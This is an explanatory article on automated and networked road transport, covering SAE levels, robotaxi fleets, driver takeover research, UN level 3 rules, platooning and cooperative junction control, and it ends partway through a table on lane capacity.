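# Human control and safety in networked automated road transport

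## What does it mean to lose control of a networked vehicle?

Automated vehicles are cars, taxis, buses and trucks in which computers do some or all of the driving. Inventors steered cars by radio in the 1920s, and a Japanese laboratory built a semi-autonomous car in 1977. In 1991 the United States allocated $650 million for research on an automated highway, where equipment in the road would have helped to drive vehicles, but the highway never opened to the public. In 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began offering rides in robotaxis, which are taxis that drive with nobody at the wheel. By late 2026 several companies ran robotaxis in American and Chinese cities and in Dubai.

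A robotaxi drives itself among ordinary traffic. In networked traffic, which exists mainly in simulations and trials, vehicles would exchange their plans, or a roadside computer would plan for all of them. They could then travel at speeds and distances from each other that human drivers could not manage. Passengers give up control in both cases, but they give up different things to different people, so an argument about one often does not hold for the other.

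### The driving task on a motorway trip

Suppose somebody travels 40 kilometres along a motorway at 110 km/h, and a road crew has closed a lane with cones halfway through the route. The driving task is the second-by-second work of that trip: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to what appears on it. Choosing the destination and choosing the departure time are not part of it.

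The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2020), defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform this whole task on a sustained basis, even if only under some conditions. NHTSA divides the work into four functions. At the roadworks, cameras and lasers pick up the cones (sensing), software classifies them and recognises a closed lane (perception), and the system chooses a gap in the next lane (planning), then steers and adjusts the speed (control). An error in any of these functions can cause the car to hit the road crew.

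SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades vehicles from 0 to 5 by how the driver and the machine divide the driving. At level 0 the driver does all of it, though the car may give warnings. At level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering. At level 2 it controls both, but the driver must still watch the road throughout. At level 3 the automated driving system (ADS) drives and watches the road. The driver may look away but must take the wheel back when the system sends a request. This return of driving to a person in the vehicle is called a takeover. At level 4 the ADS doesn't need a person to take over, but it works only in certain conditions. A level 5 system would work wherever a person could drive, and nobody has built one.

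The level describes the feature in use, so one car can move between levels during a trip. Brand names are a poor guide to the level. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", as private owners use it, is a level 2 system that the driver must supervise, while the company's robotaxis run an unsupervised version. Level 3 has been rare. Mercedes-Benz offered it for motorway traffic jams at up to 64 km/h, then replaced it with a level 2 system in January 2026. On the trip above, the Mercedes-Benz level 3 system would have worked, at most, in the queue behind the roadworks.

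Those limits on road, speed and weather make up a system's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. The company can change the domain, but the car still has to detect when it reaches the domain's limits. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), an article on a recall, 11 Waymo cars drove into closed motorway lanes after 1 October 2026. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed the domain to keep its cars away from such closures.

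An ADS that cannot continue should bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition (or "mitigated risk condition" in United Nations rules). At level 3 the driver is the usual fallback, while a level 4 vehicle has to reach this state by itself. On a motorway it should preferably stop on the hard shoulder, though some risk remains there. American rules require a truck driver who stops on the shoulder to set out warning triangles, which a truck with no driver cannot do. Federal regulators have now exempted level 4 trucks from this rule and let them use warning beacons on the cab instead, over the objections of truck drivers' and safety groups, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

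### Automated, connected and cooperative

A vehicle is automated if a machine does some or all of the driving. It is connected if it exchanges data with its maker, its operator, other vehicles or the road, whether a person or a machine is driving. In cooperative driving, vehicles or roadside computers share data or plans, and the vehicles adjust their movements to one another.

Connection, cooperation and automation are separate properties, though people often treat them as one. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Teaching Cars to Drive*, point out that a connected vehicle can be at any SAE level, including 0. A manually driven car is connected if it receives the timing of the next traffic light. Two cars whose cruise controls share braking data are cooperating, even though a driver steers each one. An ADS with no radio would be automated but neither connected nor cooperative.

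Today's robotaxis are automated and connected but cooperate very little. They navigate with onboard cameras and lasers and with detailed maps that the company prepares in advance. The network mainly carries bookings from riders' phones, new software, and remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers queries sent by the vehicle or suggests a path while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers and brakes.

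Infobae notes that remote assistance is not always enough when a high-speed road changes abruptly. Speed helps to explain why. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 31 metres a second, so if a remote worker needs ten seconds to interpret traffic cones, the car will travel about 300 metres before it gets an answer, unless it has already slowed down.

In a cooperative network, the outside computer would take part in the driving. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos describe a merging point where a computer called a coordinator collects the planned paths of automated vehicles inside a control zone and data on the human-driven vehicles nearby. The automated vehicles predict what the human drivers will do, plan around them, and replan if a driver strays too far from the prediction. On the motorway trip, such a system could open a gap in the next lane before the car reached the cones. Some researchers propose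 removing traffic lights and even lane markings if every vehicle is automated and connected. They study these ideas largely in traffic simulators and on test tracks, and one Cornell laboratory uses 70 robotic cars at 1:25 scale.

### Four kinds of control

Engineers use "control" for the last of the ADS's four functions, which is steering and braking. When passengers worry about losing control, they mean something broader that includes at least four things.

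Operating the vehicle is performing the driving task. Readiness is being able to take over that task when the automated system fails. It requires attention as well as a steering wheel, and a driver who has spent twenty kilometres reading may have lost that attention. Takeover studies measure how long drivers need to regain it. Command is the power to make the vehicle stop or change course without driving it, as a passenger does by speaking to a taxi driver. Governance is authority over which software the fleet runs, where it may go, and when it must stay off the road.

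In an ordinary car one person holds the first three and much of the fourth. Automation distributes them.

| Kind of control | Private car, levels 0–2 | Level 3 car with the ADS on | Robotaxi, level 4 | Centrally coordinated network (research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Driver, with some assistance | ADS | ADS | ADS in each vehicle, following or adjusting to a shared plan |
| Readiness to take over | Driver, at every moment | Driver, on request | No one in the car; the ADS must stop safely by itself | No one in the car; vehicles and coordinator must handle the failure |
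| Command to stop or change course | Driver | Driver | Passenger sets the destination and may request a stop; remote staff can advise | Passenger sets the destination; the coordinator shapes the path and timing |
| Governance | Owner, with the maker controlling software updates | Maker and owner, within the regulator's approval | Operating company, under regulators | Network operator, under rules still to be settled |

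Only the robotaxi column describes something people can already experience. Waymo forbids riders to touch the controls, a rule that Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) lists among those for teenage passengers. Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals for riders to touch.

Command is more divided than the table makes it look, because other people on the road also hold some of it. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on a San Francisco highway when a Waymo vehicle tried to get round them. A human driver who did that would be disobeying the police, but an ADS can follow a police officer's order only if its software recognises it as one.

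Governance is the kind of control that passengers are least likely to think about, but events in November showed how much it can affect their journeys. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported for the Associated Press that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways (motorways), calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The same day Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every other market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, so passengers there lost the service because of an incident in California.

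If three motorists misread some traffic cones, only those three learn from it. A company that governs a fleet can correct every vehicle at once, which no regulator could do with human drivers. This is a real safety advantage, provided that the correction works, but an earlier correction by Waymo had not. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 after incidents involving cones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, resumed service in July, and had similar incidents again by November. Shared software can also make many vehicles fail at once from one cause, which engineers call a correlated failure. Robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan have given cities some experience of this.

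The central argument about control concerns the last column of the table. Machines can react faster than people, so they could drive faster and closer together than people safely can. At those speeds and distances no person could step in, so driving this way would mean giving up human control.

The time gap is the number of seconds a following vehicle needs to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. At 110 km/h, a two-second gap is about 61 metres, and a half-second gap, the kind that platoons of linked vehicles aim for, is about 15 metres. A person who needed one second to look up and reach for the brake would travel about twice that shorter distance before the car began to slow.

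The argument does not apply to the robotaxis now in service. They keep to speeds and gaps that a competent human driver could handle, and Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Robotaxis have no driver because the business depends on not needing one. Whether that is safe depends on how well the ADS drives and stops, which is a separate question from whether to build traffic that no human could safely take over.

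### How much driverless service exists

Waymo is the largest American operator. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, across 15 markets, according to Infobae. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 436 million kilometres) with nobody at the wheel, and the total was growing by some 50 million miles a quarter, according to *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) in the Spanish newspaper El Español.

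The recent trend is less clear. Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides in late March, and its spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November. Yet *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* (2026), a summary by the forecasting site FutureSearch, shows weekly driverless miles rising by about half between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million. Some of the extra driving may be empty, and the public ride figure may be out of date. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, although the company also completed a record 1,528,823 rides there in September, about 357,000 a week. The public figure is well short of the million rides a week that Waymo forecast for the end of 2026 in its *2025 year in review* (2025).

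Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, is the main operator in China with published figures. Baidu (2026) reports operations in 30 cities as of October, about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and more than 390 million in total. The 30 cities include some where the company is only testing, such as London and Hong Kong. The distance figures do not separate driving with an empty driver's seat from driving under supervision. Even at face value, Apollo Go's quarterly distance is less than half of the roughly 80 million kilometres Waymo was adding per quarter by mid-2026.

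Tesla's numbers need the most care. On 2 December 2026 the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether the total included supervised driving. A crowd-sourced tracker counts more than 1,300 vehicles in the Tesla fleet. According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), the Texas state register alone listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles in mid-November, compared with 1,321 for Waymo. The article cautions that a registered car may not be carrying riders.

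Driverless trucks are fewer, but they work on the long highway routes where the motorway example applies most directly. The American developer Aurora expects to have 200 in operation by the end of 2026. Charger Logistics, a Canadian-American haulier, has agreed to take 500 more trucks with Aurora's system, with deliveries expected in 2027 and 2028. Aurora has told shareholders that it projects tens of thousands by 2030.

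Private individuals, as well as companies, may soon own cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month, with deliveries planned for December. Buyers would own the car outright but have no way to drive it.

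## Can a person take back control in time?

Level 2 and level 3 cars both need a person who isn't driving to stay able to drive, as a supervisor in level 2 and as a stand-by in level 3. Psychologists described the problems with both jobs decades before either kind of car was on sale.

### Why watching is harder than driving

Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

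Experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks, and an operator who has seen it work for months will not be looking. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than the operator can. Drivers of automated cars have the same problem. By the time a driver can see that the car has not slowed for traffic cones, some of the time to respond has gone.

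Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and better-than-average skill is needed. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process, which takes time. Operators in manually run plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge wrote that a person who has to act at once can act only on minimum information. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, which later operators would not have.

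In *Shared Authority Concerns in Automated Driving Applications*, a paper written at MIT around 2013, Cummings and Ryan reviewed the early driving experiments and concluded that this carries over to cars. Drivers in highly automated cars paid less attention, used their phones more, and were slower to recognise an emergency and to brake for it. The experiments also showed some benefits, with lower average speeds and more distance between vehicles. Cummings and Ryan also cited a 2009 case from aviation, in which the two pilots of Northwest Flight 188, with the autopilot on, fell into conversation, opened their laptops and flew past Minneapolis. The pilots realised only when a flight attendant asked about the landing time. Motorists have far less training than these pilots.

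*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on people working with automated systems in general, which found that the more of the task the machine did, the more people's performance suffered when it failed. Lu and colleagues also proposed classifying cars by what the driver is doing, whereas the SAE levels describe what the driver is supposed to do. Under their scheme, a level 2 driver and a level 3 driver who are both absorbed in their phones are in the same state, although only the level 3 driver is allowed to be.

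There is less evidence that automation erodes skill in drivers than in pilots, whom the American aviation regulator advised in 2013 to fly by hand more often to keep their skills. A driver whose system works only in motorway queues still does nearly all of their own driving, so their skills have had little chance to fade. The concern grows as systems cover more of each trip, and it is greatest for people who learn to drive with such a system.

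### What happens in a takeover

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 110 km/h towards the closed lane on the motorway trip while the driver watches a film on the central screen. The car sounds an alert. The driver has to notice it, understand what it means, look up, put both hands on the wheel and move a foot to the pedals, perhaps after putting down a drink. Most people do this part quickly.

The next part is harder to observe. The driver has to work out that the lane is closing, that there is a lorry alongside and that a car is coming up behind it. They then have to choose between braking and changing lanes, and carry out the manoeuvre with steering that suits the speed. A driver who steers before assessing the traffic and choosing what to do can have both hands on the wheel within two seconds and still swerve into the lorry.

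Most experiments time the first part of a takeover, up to the driver's response. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when the alert included a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded later if they were holding a device or doing something they had to look at.

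A short takeover time is not necessarily a good sign, since people also react fast when they can see that they have little time. In *Take Over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave 32 people in a driving simulator five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With five seconds, people decided sooner but generally made worse decisions.

Drivers take longer to resume control when there is no emergency, and their times vary widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at motorway speed with no hazard ahead. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and designers have to plan for the slowest drivers.

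Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, studied how people drive after taking back the wheel. In their simulator, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control, in which time a car at 110 km/h travels more than a kilometre. The length of a takeover therefore depends on whether it means touching the controls, which takes roughly three seconds, or driving well, which takes more than half a minute. The first figure alone can't show whether the driver is safe.

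All of these experiments took place entirely or mostly in simulators, where nobody can be hurt, so participants may have been careless. Another bias has the opposite effect on the results.

Real takeovers could well be slower than these figures, because people in an experiment expect to be tested and someone on their two-hundredth uneventful commute does not. The practice effect that Zhang and colleagues measured also supports this.

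### The ten seconds in the UN rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for level 3 cars and covers motorway-type roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions. The UN treaty register lists 57 parties, which do not include the United States or China. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

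While the system drives, it must monitor the driver under rules that allow reading but not sleeping. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the system must ask the driver to take over. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it asks the driver to take over.

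The request to take over, called a transition demand, combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and the car's own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving. The warning must intensify within four seconds. The system keeps driving meanwhile. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure. The car puts on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, on the hard shoulder if it can get there safely and otherwise in its own lane, and stays there until somebody drives it away.

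A car on a motorway travels a long way in ten seconds. The figures in the table are for a car that holds its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the strongest braking the manoeuvre should normally use.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Further distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | about 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m |

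A car travelling at 130 km/h may not have half a kilometre of clear road ahead, so the regulation requires the automated system to handle emergencies itself. The system must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it operates at, and must brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. It may also slow down during the ten seconds.

The regulation covers the handover less completely. A driver who takes the wheel in response to the demand gets control once the system has confirmed that they are attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Steering firmly, or braking with a hand on the wheel, also ends automated driving. None of these checks can establish whether the driver has understood the scene. If Merat and colleagues' figure holds on real roads, a driver who responds after eight seconds will still be steering unsteadily half a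 minute later. The car may give some corrective steering in the meantime, and its emergency braking must stay on.

### Where level 3 cars stand in 2026

Very few people have used such a system. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported in February 2026 that only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS offered one in Germany, and that both makers were withdrawing it.

Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, with a limit of 60 km/h that it later raised to 95 km/h (Auto.cz, *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*). BMW's level 3 system stayed at 60 km/h. According to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026), it did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or below 3°C. It cost €5,110, while BMW's new level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road, costs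 €1,450 on the iX3. BMW's head of development said that demand for level 3 was too low to make a profit. S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its own level 3 programme in 2025.

Drive Pilot was the only certified level 3 system in the United States. Its top speed was low, and Jacobs notes in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that it also worked only on approved highways in California and Nevada in clear daylight, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Mercedes-Benz had also ended its contract with the company that supplied the system's laser sensors, and that company later went bankrupt.

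Reports differ on Mercedes's plans for level 3. Perez writes in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company plans to skip level 3 and go to level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz reports that a level 3 successor for speeds up to 130 km/h is still in development, without a launch date, and that the head of driver assistance said in June that the company was not giving up on level 3. The second account is more detailed, but a system with no launch date may never reach customers.

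China is cautiously moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two models, a Changan limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*. The government introduced mandatory safety standards in August 2026, and a second batch of approvals was under way in October, according to *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Volkswagen hopes to deliver level 3 cars in China in the second half of 2027. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD has a permit for speeds up to 120 km/h, but only for testing.

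The first level 3 car on the road was a Honda saloon, which the company leased to about 100 customers in Japan from 2021. Japanese carmakers are now focusing on level 2++, in which the car handles most situations but the driver must keep watching. *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan* (Ziegler, 2026) reports plans for such cars from the 2027 financial year, and Toyota aims to put the technology in private cars from 2028, according to News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028*.

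The German makers blamed their retreat from level 3 on cost, weak demand and the narrow conditions in which their systems worked. They did not say that drivers had failed to take over, so the retreat is poor evidence that takeovers are unsafe. But customers are now getting level 2 systems that do more and more of the driving while requiring constant attention. Bainbridge thought people could not keep up that kind of monitoring for long.

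### Should designers remove the person?

If people are bad at both supervising a car and taking over from it, it seems to follow that a car should never ask them to do either. Cummings and Ryan leaned toward this view, expecting most of the benefits of driverless cars to come only when every car is fully autonomous.

The evidence supports only part of that inference. Designers cannot rely on a surprised driver to keep the car safe, so a level 3 system has to be safe even if nobody responds to its takeover request. But slow driver responses are not evidence that the system can drive safely alone. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 had no driver who could be distracted or botch a takeover.

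Bainbridge advised that a system should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within a few seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process at all. By this advice, vehicles following one another half a second apart should not rely on a driver to respond, and they should not travel that close together until the automatic response is good enough.

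A person who cannot take over within three seconds to steer around cones may still be able to drive the car off the motorway two minutes later, once it has stopped. If the vehicle has no steering wheel, the occupant cannot do this, and someone else has to come and move it.

Those who want to keep the driver can also argue for better arrangements. Alerts can use sound and vibration, and drivers can practise. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and a car could likewise have the driver take over on an easy stretch of road from time to time. Cummings and Ryan wanted systems that explain their limits to the driver and detect when the driver is doing badly. Warnings could also come earlier. A connected car that received the position of the roadworks two kilometres ahead could give 65 seconds' notice at 110 km/h. That is just about enough time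 for Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver to take the wheel and then have Merat and colleagues' 40 seconds to settle before reaching the cones.

Better monitoring does not always prevent crashes, as Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) showed in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. On a test track, drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes before the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. This problem is most serious at level 2, where the driver gets no alert to act.

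A car can give a long warning only if it knows about the problem well in advance, as it can with roadworks on a map but not with a load falling off a lorry. If a car can drive safely for a full minute after recognising that it will soon face conditions it can't handle, it can probably use that minute to find somewhere to stop. As warnings get longer, the driver's role therefore shifts from preventing a crash towards preventing a stranded car, and 40 seconds of unsteady steering matters much less for that purpose.

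## How can a network drive many vehicles together?

When cars travel too close together for their drivers to react in time, machines have to respond to a braking car. A car's own radar can provide part of that response, and messages from other vehicles or roadside computers can make it faster. What a vehicle gives up by using these messages depends on what they contain.

*Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, by Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues, explains the four classes of cooperation defined by SAE International, which also defines the automation levels. On the motorway trip with the closed lane, a class A message would report that a car near the cones is braking. A class B message would report that a car in the next lane intends to stay there. In class C, the two cars would agree, before either moved, that one will open a gap for the other. In class D, a roadside computer would prescribe a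 path to both of them. In classes A and B, the onboard system still decides what to do with the information. In class C, its plan depends on another vehicle keeping to an agreement, and in class D, another computer makes the plan.

### Why a line of cars amplifies braking

Adaptive cruise control, a common feature in new cars, measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts speed accordingly. According to Giordano, Segata and colleagues, in *The joint network/control design of platooning algorithms can enforce guaranteed safety constraints*, commercial systems keep a time gap of at least one second, which is 36 metres at 130 km/h. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds radio messages, typically ten a second, that carry the position, speed and acceleration of other vehicles. A message can announce braking before the car ahead begins to slow, when radar cannot yet detect it. Messages can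 also come from vehicles that are out of sight.

Shorter gaps are safe only if the line of cars is string-stable, meaning that a disturbance at the front does not grow as it travels towards the back. Suppose the first car in a line slows from 110 to 100 km/h. The second car responds a little late and gets too close, so it has to drop to perhaps 97 km/h for a while to restore the gap. If the third car also responds late, it has to slow down even more. Far enough back, a car may have to stop, even though the first one slowed only slightly. In a tightly spaced line, the growing disturbance can close a gap completely and cause a collision.

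The two main remedies are to keep a constant time gap between cars, so that the distance grows with speed, or to send each car data directly from the leader as well. With the leader's data, all the cars can respond at about the same time, so the delays no longer add up along the line. Giordano and colleagues note that cars which receive data only from the vehicle directly ahead cannot keep a fixed distance, such as 5 metres regardless of speed, and remain string-stable. A line of vehicles that keeps such short gaps by radio is called a platoon.

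### Six metres at 120 km/h

Two cars are travelling 6 metres apart at 120 km/h (33.3 metres a second), a time gap of 0.18 seconds. The leader brakes hard, at 6 m/s².

After one second the leader is travelling 6 m/s slower than the car behind, and the gap has shrunk to 3 metres. If the driver behind then brakes just as hard, the speed difference stays at 6 m/s, so the cars close the last 3 metres in half a second and collide at a difference of about 22 km/h. One second is a quick reaction for somebody who was not driving. People in takeover experiments took 2.7 seconds on average. A driver who took that long would still be reacting when the cars hit, 1.4 seconds after the leader started braking, at a difference of about 31 km/h.

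If the car behind acts on a braking message instead and brakes as hard as the leader, it travels further than the leader by its speed multiplied by its delay. A delay of 0.18 seconds adds 6 metres, so the cars stop with their bumpers just touching. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, they stop 2.7 metres apart.

Equal braking matters as much as a short delay. If the follower could brake at only 5 m/s², it would need another 18.5 metres to stop, and no message could arrive early enough to make up for that. Cars at this spacing must therefore all brake at the same rate, one that the weakest of them can achieve.

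Even an alert driver cannot react in 0.18 seconds, so the spacing rules out a human fallback whether or not the car has a steering wheel and pedals.

### Platoons on real roads

*Reliable and Efficient Broadcast Routing Using Multipoint Relays Over VANET* (2022) reports that PATH, a Californian research programme, ran four cars 4 metres apart at highway speed in 1994. In August 1997, PATH showed an eight-car platoon to the public in San Diego as part of the American automated highway programme. The cars followed magnets in the road surface, changed lanes, and joined and left the platoon under automatic control, and more than 1,000 visitors rode in them. The demonstration took place on lanes without ordinary traffic. It showed that the control method worked, but not how often such a platoon would crash in years of daily use.

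SARTRE, a project that the European Commission funded from 2009 to 2012, tested a platoon among other motorists. A professional driver drove the lorry at the front, and the vehicles behind steered, accelerated and braked automatically. In May 2012 a second lorry and three Volvo cars followed the lead lorry for 200 kilometres on a motorway near Barcelona, at 85 km/h with gaps of about 6 metres, or a quarter of a second. The people in the cars relied on the lead lorry's driver as well as on the automated systems.

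Lorry makers took up platooning because a lorry in another's slipstream burns less fuel. Platoons could also increase the capacity of roads. The PATH researchers estimated that groups of three would let a lane carry about 1,500 lorries an hour, twice the usual number. In Germany, MAN and the haulier DB Schenker ran pairs of lorries between Munich and Nuremberg in 2018 and 2019, at gaps of 15 to 21 metres and with a driver in each cab. The companies reported fuel savings of 3 to 4%, well below the 10% or so that promoters had hoped for.

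Daimler, then the largest lorry maker, gave up on platooning in January 2019. It said that its tests had saved less fuel than expected even in perfect conditions, and that lorries lost more of the saving whenever they had to accelerate to rejoin a broken platoon. Newer lorries were already so aerodynamic that slipstreaming added little. Platooning saved no wages either, because every lorry still needed a driver. Daimler moved its money to level 4 lorries, which can save wages without having to travel with other lorries. Its decision was commercial, so it is little evidence of whether platoons are safe.

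### Junctions without signals

Vehicles in crossing streams of traffic have to agree on who goes first, so a shared braking signal is not enough. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes replacing traffic lights with a computer that divides the junction into a grid of tiles and takes bookings for them. An approaching vehicle sends a request that describes how it will cross. The computer simulates the crossing and checks whether any tile on the vehicle's path is already booked for the same moment. If all the tiles are free, it confirms the reservation, and the vehicle must cross in that slot. Otherwise, it rejects the request and the vehicle tries again later. A vehicle that cannot keep its slot has to cancel it or request another.

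The basic rule is first come, first served, although the system can also imitate a traffic light. In simulations it clearly outperformed lights and stop signs. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) summarises the result as a drastic cut in delays when traffic is balanced and every vehicle is autonomous. Other researchers have since proposed auctioning the slots, which would let whoever runs the junction sell priority and so raise a governance question that traffic lights do not.

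The condition that every vehicle be autonomous is hard to meet. A human driver can't book a tile, and early attempts to include human drivers kept traffic lights for them and assumed they made up less than a tenth of traffic. In *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024) tried a method for ordinary mixed traffic at a small junction without signals in Ulm, Germany. Roadside sensors fed a nearby computer, which told three automated test cars when to cross. Each car still planned its own path and checked that it could safely keep to its time window. Human drivers received no instructions, so the computer had to plan around every turn they might make.

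In the test, the car with right of way yielded so that two others could cross at once. The team drove the scene five times under normal priority rules and 32 times under one of two planning programs. The two other cars each saved about 7 seconds, while the car that yielded rarely lost more than 2. Average speed rose from under 18 km/h to about 27 km/h.

The gain came with smaller gaps between cars. In the team's simulations of fully automated traffic, the faster planning program left less than a second between one car clearing a shared spot and the next entering it in 35% of scenes, compared with 4% without cooperation. The more cautious program saved less time but kept the figure to 7%. When half the simulated vehicles had human drivers, the computer found a cooperative manoeuvre in only about a third of scenes. Neither program accounted for pedestrians or cyclists, so the results do not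 yet apply to an ordinary town junction.

### When the roadside computer plans the path

The cars at Ulm received time windows. In Braunschweig, engineers from the German aerospace centre DLR and the research institute FZI had the roadside computer plan the whole path. They presented the results in June 2026, and Mizdrak and colleagues describe the trial as the first of its kind on public urban roads.

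The junction has traffic lights and carried normal traffic. Cameras, radar and laser sensors on poles tracked everything that moved. The computer combined this data with position reports from two automated research cars, predicted what the other road users would do, and sent each research car a path to follow. Inside the managed area, a car gave this path priority over its own plan if the path passed the car's safety checks. It also kept its own backup path in case the messages stopped. When it left the area, it went back to following its own plan.

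Cars sent a report and received a reply in a median of 49 milliseconds and at most 69. Even in 69 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels less than a metre. No messages were lost. The hardest braking was a gentle 1.4 m/s², and the safety drivers and passengers said they could not feel the switch between onboard and roadside control. A switch they cannot feel is good for comfort, but it also means that nobody in the car could tell from the ride alone which computer had caused a mistake.

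The trial shows that the method can work with two cars at one junction in favourable conditions. The engineers did not test it with heavy traffic, sudden obstructions or lost messages. They also could not compare the runs with ordinary driving, so they could not measure whether roadside planning made the junction safer or quicker.

### Where the 12,000 figure comes from

Advocates of networked traffic often say that it could raise a motorway lane's capacity from about 2,200 vehicles an hour to 12,000. The estimate goes back to Tientrakool, Ho and Maxemchuk (2011), in *Highway Capacity Benefits from Using Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication and Sensors for Collision Avoidance*. They calculated that capacity would rise by about 43% if every vehicle used sensors alone, and by about 273% if every vehicle also communicated. Popular versions sometimes wrongly credit the 273% to automated cars in general,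 but most of that gain depends on communication.

The workings are in Tientrakool (2011), in *Reliable Neighborcast Protocol for Vehicular Ad hoc Networks*, a doctoral dissertation. At 100 km/h they give these results:

| All vehicles in the lane | Average safe gap | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by people | 30.6 m | 2,869 |
| Braking automatically, using sensors only | 19.9 m | 4,131 |
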